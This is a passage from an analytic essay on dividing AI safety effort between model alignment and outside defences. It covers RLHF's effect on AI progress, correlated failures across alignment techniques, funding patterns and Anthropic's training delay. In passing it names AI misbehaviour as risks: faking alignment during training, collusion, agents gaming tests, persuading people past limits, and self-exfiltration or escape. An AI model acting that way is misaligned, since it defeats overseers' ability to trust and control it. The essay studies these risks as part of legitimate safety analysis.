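Dockweiler and colleagues think AI chatbots could strengthen this pull. Suppose a chatbot helps people drink less, and one user lives near many shops that sell alcohol. The chatbot can use that fact to estimate the user's risk and adjust its advice, but the number of shops stays the same. The better the chatbot becomes at advising individuals, the more attractive it may look compared with a slow campaign to change licensing rules.

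They separate what follows from the chatbot's design from what may happen to budgets. A system that only talks to individuals can't change licensing rules. Whether its success takes money from people who could change them is an open question, but their argument doesn't depend on the answer. They propose a test of a related idea, that the more closely a programme adapts to individuals, the less it tries to change social conditions. The test would compare programmes of the same general type, because comparing different types would show only that individual programmes address individuals.

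AI safety has a similar imbalance in what researchers can measure. A developer can run a model through thousands of test cases before and after a change in training and measure how far misconduct fell, but nobody can run the same country with and without a new liability law. Chater and Loewenstein make this point about randomised trials, which suit measures that researchers can give to some people and withhold from others. A funder who insists on controlled comparisons will tend to choose work on individual models, even where an ecosystem intervention would prevent more harm.

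### Did alignment speed up AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of alignment work with commercial value. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. Before this training, a language model often behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that RLHF makes a model less likely to insult its users and more useful to them, so companies want it whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

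Some people in AI safety therefore think the research did harm. If RLHF made ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT set off a race between large companies, alignment researchers helped shorten the time the rest of society had to prepare. Andrew Critch has argued that research on learning human preferences mostly helps companies release usable products quickly and does little to prevent catastrophe.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that avoiding RLHF might have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later, and that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it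 fails or build better ones.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

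The gap between Christiano and Habryka narrowed as they compared figures. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would mean RLHF itself brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

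Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that RLHF had been essential. Sydney was hostile to some users, and Habryka thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But that belief was based on another forum member's guess, so the example is weak evidence.

All these figures are informed guesses, and Christiano was judging the value of his own work. Still, they suggest that the acceleration was real but modest for any one product. Many organisations take months or years to fix known security weaknesses, so losing a few weeks would rarely decide whether they were ready. The loss could be serious if every improvement in alignment brought the next model forward by a similar amount.

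A safety method's commercial value is also an advantage, because companies adopt profitable methods without a law requiring them. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, including any performance. A method with a high safety tax would do less to speed up AI, but competing companies would be less likely to use it.

### When several protections fail together

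Developers who rely on defence-in-depth expect one protection to catch what another misses. In Dung and Mai's example, a developer replaces a single protection that fails in 1% of dangerous cases with ten weaker ones that each fail in 10%. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in 0.1¹⁰ of cases, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail on the same cases, they fail together in 10% of cases, ten times as often as the single protection.

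Multiplying the two failure rates works only if the failures are independent. The chance that both protections fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails in those same cases. That second probability stays at 10% if the failures are independent, but a shared weakness raises it.

Even a rare shared weakness matters a great deal. In the last column of the table below, each protection still fails in 10% of cases, but in 1% of cases a shared weakness makes them all fail at once.

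| Number of protections | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

With the shared weakness, adding seven more protections to the first three brings almost no benefit, because all ten fail in the same 1% of cases.

Dung and Mai then ask how much real alignment techniques overlap. They take seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

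- Developers won't pay the safety tax.
- Capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing one.
- Good conduct learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

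| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
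| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but both carry a high safety tax. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than competing companies to develop them. They also see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two may fail together only if good conduct doesn't carry over to new situations. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

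Six of the seven techniques depend on good conduct carrying over to new situations, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has found that it does not do so reliably. If a developer combines several of these techniques, they could all fail in the same unfamiliar situation.

The counts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques can share a condition and still fail on different cases. Some entries are also debatable. The discussion of iterated amplification mentions deception and collusion as possible problems, and including them would raise the technique's count from two to four.

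The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which Dung and Mai think could be valuable because they work differently. This is a good argument for ecosystem interventions. Suppose alignment training fails in 10% of dangerous cases. The developer could add a second training method that fails in only 8% of cases overall, but in 60% of those where the first fails. Both would fail in 6% of cases. If the developer instead added a cruder outside control that misses 20% of cases, regardless of whether the training worked, both safeguards would fail in only 2%.

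Outside controls aren't automatically independent of the model. If a bank uses one language model to advise customers and a similar one to check for fraud, both may have the same blind spot. A limit on transfer size avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement.

### How the strategies help each other

Better-behaved models are less dangerous in themselves, and they can also strengthen the ecosystem by helping to defend it. AI already finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, and agents could help with more of the repairs if maintainers could trust them. But an agent that cheats might change a program so that it passes the tests while the flaw remains, and a company would be unwise to give such an agent access to its code and passwords.

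Information from deployment helps developers in return. OpenAI's trials did not reveal how badly its 2025 update flattered users, but the problem became obvious soon after release. The attack on a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise gave researchers a scenario to replay with newer models. Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply more such cases and let companies test for each other's failures. But someone may get hurt before the developer learns anything, so learning from deployment works best for faults that are common, mild and quick to correct.

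Systemic measures can sometimes build support for more action too. Chater and Loewenstein's reply discusses a study that found England's plastic bag charge changed shoppers' behaviour and increased support for other charges on plastic waste.

### Could outside defences become an excuse?

If mail filters stopped nearly all phishing, a developer might see little reason to stop its model from writing phishing emails. This would be partly sensible, because a safeguard that would prevent 100 frauds without a filter prevents only 10 if the filter already stops 90% of them. The developer might do more good by working on something else.

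Relying on outside defences becomes an excuse for leaving out a safeguard when other people pay for the decision. The developer saves the cost of the safeguard, while mail providers have to keep improving their filters and victims bear the losses when the filters fail. If a developer judges a release by how much risk it adds to the world, every outside defence also makes the release look safer, even one that may not last.

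The closest evidence again comes from climate policy. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and many worry that the prospect of it will make people less willing to cut emissions. In a survey experiment that Chater and Loewenstein cite, people who read about it were more likely to support a carbon tax, perhaps because such a drastic remedy made the problem seem more serious. But the participants weren't running companies that would save money by doing less, so the result is only slightly reassuring about AI developers.

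DNA screening may offer a better test. If the European Union makes screening compulsory, as the European Commission has proposed, researchers could ask leading models the same dangerous biology questions before and after the rules take effect. A fall in refusals would suggest that developers were relying on screening, although an unrelated change in the models could have the same effect.

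## How should safety effort be divided?

People who support both strategies still have to decide how to divide effort between them. A researcher who spends a year on alignment can't spend that year helping hospitals secure their computers. Governments, companies and charities also have limited budgets, and each decides separately what to fund.

### Where the effort goes now

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help them classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as work on safety or reliability. They then gave each institution credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper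 for OpenAI.

On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release. Even among papers on testing, only about 15 to 35% dealt substantively with systems already in use.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest a risk in real use. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for authorship.

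| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |

All the subjects they searched for made up 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so it doesn't mean that 96% of their safety work ignores deployment. The number of papers on moderation and filtering is more informative. Only four in the whole collection examined these safeguards, which are among the most common in use.

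Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain part of the pattern, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms people. They also blame a focus on existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger.

Apart from research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, the count includes only papers that mention a term such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract, so it would miss a university paper on patching software or screening DNA orders if the paper never mentioned AI. It also excludes Chinese developers, government institutes and safety work that companies don't publish, and its data end before the incidents of 2026. Finally, the split between work before and after release doesn't match the split between the two strategies. Account monitoring, for example, happens after release but is still per-model work. The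 count is good evidence that leading companies publish much more about their models than about what happens to the people who use them, but poor evidence of how much the world spends on ecosystem interventions.

Recent announcements suggest that more money is going to defences outside the models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to help people who protect essential services. The OpenAI Foundation has made AI resilience one of its three initial priority programmes. Meanwhile, Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team.

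These figures are hard to compare. Part of OpenAI's billion is subsidised access to its own cybersecurity models, which may cost the company less than the stated value. Such access is also different from paying volunteers to review patches, which is where open-source security has been short of help.

### The case for resilience first

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience should be the overall approach to catastrophic risk. They base much of their case on how slowly new technology changes what people do, and their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines, and the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics.

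They see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

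If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to notice problems and respond. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers to interrupt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their forecast could be wrong, which is another reason to favour measures that would help whether or not it is right, such as better computer security. But they think drastic restrictions meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

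This is a good argument for doing the cheap and useful things first, but institutions that are slow to change are also slow to defend themselves. Criminals can start using AI agents without the kind of redesign a factory would need. Attacks with such agents rose within a few months in 2026, mostly through known weaknesses that organisations had not fixed. The figures on working hours are also two years old. The argument for resilience is strongest if attackers adopt AI slowly and defenders adopt it quickly, but there is little sign of that so far.

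### The case for alignment first

People who expect AI systems far more capable than humans often reach the opposite conclusion. Outside defences work because attackers have limited skill, time and patience. A much more capable system could find flaws nobody had thought of, try many approaches at once, and persuade people to let it through. A bank's limit on transfers doesn't protect against a system that can persuade somebody to raise it. If every outside defence would eventually fail, safety depends on whether the system tries to do harm.

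Lifland (2026) comes close to this position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland argues that nobody should develop AI that could threaten human existence until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. The group thinks learning this will take researchers more than a year or two, even with AI's help.

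One reply is that defenders will have powerful AI too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. That could keep outside defences useful for much longer. But defence of this kind works only if the defending systems are trustworthy, so alignment is still necessary.

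Putting alignment first means solving it before building certain systems, but it leaves open where most of the money should go. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development and then negotiate an international slowdown, because the United States' lead over China is too short for the years of work that alignment may need. Such a treaty is an ecosystem intervention. Without one, a company could solve alignment and still be in danger from a rival that hadn't.

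Some people give different answers for current and future systems. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

### Dividing the work by who can do it

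Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions structural risks, which arise from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. That is a sensible choice for a developer, which can retrain its model but can't rewrite a country's labour laws. This doesn't mean structural risks are smaller, though, and if every developer makes the same choice, somebody else has to work on them.

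Others want every organisation that adopts AI to have its own people with safety skills. American regulators set a precedent in 2011, when they told banks to manage the risk that a model they rely on is wrong, even if another company built it. The bank has to have the model's results challenged by someone who understands the model but didn't build it. The EU's AI Act likewise puts duties on both the companies that make high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants, and the organisations that use them.

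The case for spreading safety work across the organizations that deploy AI is strong where failures depend on local details. For example, a hospital knows which of its programs an agent needs to access, which the AI developer doesn't know. The case is weaker for research on what happens inside a model, which requires the model's weights and a lot of computing power. A few dozen specialists would probably get less of this research done scattered across a few dozen banks than working together.

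In a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals by IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, and the company Credo AI, about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. About half of the people doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. These departments may produce good policies, but a policy alone won't stop an AI agent with too much access from deleting the wrong file.

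### Anthropic's delay and the value of time

Slowing AI development could give both strategies more time. Amodei argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents that was equally misaligned could do catastrophic damage. He thought developers could greatly reduce the danger by using one or two extra years to improve alignment before models reach critical abilities. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weaker models of the time.

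On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. According to Deutscher, OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next model.

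Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers continue the waiting periods as AI does a growing share of the research.

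| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous abilities or full automation |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks for AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait after each new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low, but even a week would be far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the delay may use up a good part of Anthropic's lead even if it doesn't give everybody else much longer to prepare.

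The delay could still be worthwhile because Anthropic can use it to strengthen security before training. If thieves stole the new model's weights, they could run it without any of the company's safeguards, so better security protects the value of the alignment work. The outside world gains less from the delay because a hospital, for example, can't replace its old computers in three days, and won't do it even in a year unless someone pays for the work.

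Outsiders also can't easily tell what the company has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Amodei also supports having independent evaluators inside the company, which would be a better safeguard than relying on a whistleblower.

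In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this objection by asking for laws that would bind every frontier company, including Anthropic.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model with invented numbers shows why people who agree on the facts about alignment can still disagree about budgets. Suppose that the chance of harm in a dangerous situation is

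q[(1 − m)p + m]

Here m is the share of dangerous activity that takes place on AI models beyond the reach of alignment work, such as open-weight copies whose users have removed the safeguards. These AI models are assumed to always attempt the harm. The remaining share, 1 − m, takes place on aligned models, which fail with probability p. Finally, q is the chance that the environment fails to stop an attempt.

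Suppose p = 0.1, m = 0.3 and q = 0.2. Then 1,000 dangerous situations lead to 74 harms. Aligned models cause only 14 of them, although they handle 70% of the activity. The table compares the effect of halving each number with the effect of aligning every model.

| Change | Harms if m = 0.3 | Harms if m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 20 |
| Halve p (better alignment) | 67 | 10 |
| Halve m (alignment reaches more models) | 47 | – |
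| Halve q (better outside defences) | 37 | 10 |

If 30% of the activity comes from unaligned models, halving the failure rate of aligned models reduces harm by only about 9%. Halving q, the chance that an attempt gets past external defenses, reduces harm by 50%, because defenses such as mail filters and software patches work against every AI model. If all models are aligned, either improvement halves the harm.

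If nothing can reduce q, as many people fear with a superintelligent system, only p and m matter. With these numbers, halving m does much more good than halving p. That would favour spreading good safeguards to more developers, or preventing some models from being built, over perfecting the safest model.

The table compares equal proportional changes, which may take very different amounts of effort. Halving q prevents about five times as much harm as halving p, so improving alignment is still the better choice if halving p takes less than a fifth of the effort of halving q. It might, because retraining cut misconduct on Anthropic's three tests from 22% to about 1%, while open-source maintainers have struggled to keep up with reports of flaws. If p also fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in ordinary use, total harm would fall by 32% even with m at 0.3.

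However, displacement can offset the benefit of a stricter safeguard. If the safeguard halves p but drives enough users to unprotected models to raise m from 30% to about 34%, the whole gain disappears.

The formula also counts every harm equally, which leaves out the most important disagreement. If the aligned models are also the most capable, and a failure by one of them does ten times as much damage as a failure elsewhere, halving p reduces total damage by 35% instead of 9%. If such a failure does a hundred times as much damage, the reduction is 48%, nearly as good as halving q. Someone who worries about fraud and someone who worries about a misaligned superintelligence can therefore use the same formula and recommend opposite budgets.

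### Questions to ask about each risk

The numbers differ so much between risks that a single division of effort for "AI safety" makes little sense. It is more useful to ask a few questions about each risk separately.

The right division depends partly on how concentrated the harm is. If most of it comes from a few products, m is small and their developers can prevent most of the harm. This is probably true of harm from conversations with suicidal users, because most people use one of a few popular chatbots. A risk spread over thousands of small models is closer to the kind Rose had in mind for the population strategy.

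The right division also depends on how predictable the harm is. A developer can train a model to refuse a request only if something in the request or the account suggests danger. When nobody can tell in advance which use will cause harm, general defences and better information are more promising. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers access to records of how people use deployed systems. Verified academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. These records could make some unpredictable harms predictable, though companies would need strong privacy protections before sharing them.

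A safeguard on one model prevents less harm than its developer's records suggest if people can easily switch to another model and do the same thing. This is a strong reason not to rely on refusals to stop phishing. It hardly matters for safeguards against bad medical advice, since few patients would look for a chatbot that gives worse advice.

The more severe a harm is, the less society can rely on learning from its mistakes. Nobody can withdraw an engineered pandemic the way a developer can withdraw a bad chatbot update. For harms on that scale, it makes sense to fund several different protections, even when each looks expensive, and to check that they don't share a weakness.

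Some measures also take much longer than others to work. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous situations in the model arise every year. Better training prevents seven harms a year from the start, while a new law prevents 37 a year but takes three years to pass and enforce. The law will have prevented more harms in total from about eight months into the fourth year. A government that expects the danger to peak within two years should not rely on the law, but if it never starts on slow measures, it will not have them in place for later dangers either.

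Finally, the division should depend on who can act and whether they would do so anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to make models honest and pleasant to use. Open-source maintainers attract much less money because their work gives millions of users a small benefit each, which is another case of the prevention paradox, and few of those users will pay for it. Public and charitable funders can often achieve more by funding such neglected work than by adding to what companies already do. Some alignment research is neglected too, especially on methods that would make a model safer but less profitable.

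The table applies these questions to six risks. Its suggestions are about how to spend the next addition to a budget and don't imply that anyone should stop existing work.

| Risk | What matters most | Where more effort looks useful |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | A few popular products probably account for most of it | Training and testing those products |
| Phishing | Criminals can switch models, and the requests look innocent | Mail filters and checks on payments |
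| Attacks on known software flaws | They are happening now, and open-weight models are good enough | Patching, and paid help for maintainers |
| Help with making a pathogen | The harm could be enormous, and few people need the most dangerous advice | Refusals for specific requests, and DNA screening |
| A misaligned system far more capable than people | Outside defences may fail, and few developers could build it | Alignment, and rules on when anyone may build it |
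| People gradually losing influence | No single model is at fault | Laws and institutions |

People will dispute some of these entries, particularly the last two, because they depend on forecasts that nobody can yet check. A funder who is unsure could start with measures that help under several forecasts, such as better security around model weights and faster patching. Better security makes it harder for criminals to steal the weights and for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the company. Faster patching reduces the damage from human attackers today and from any agents that escape later.
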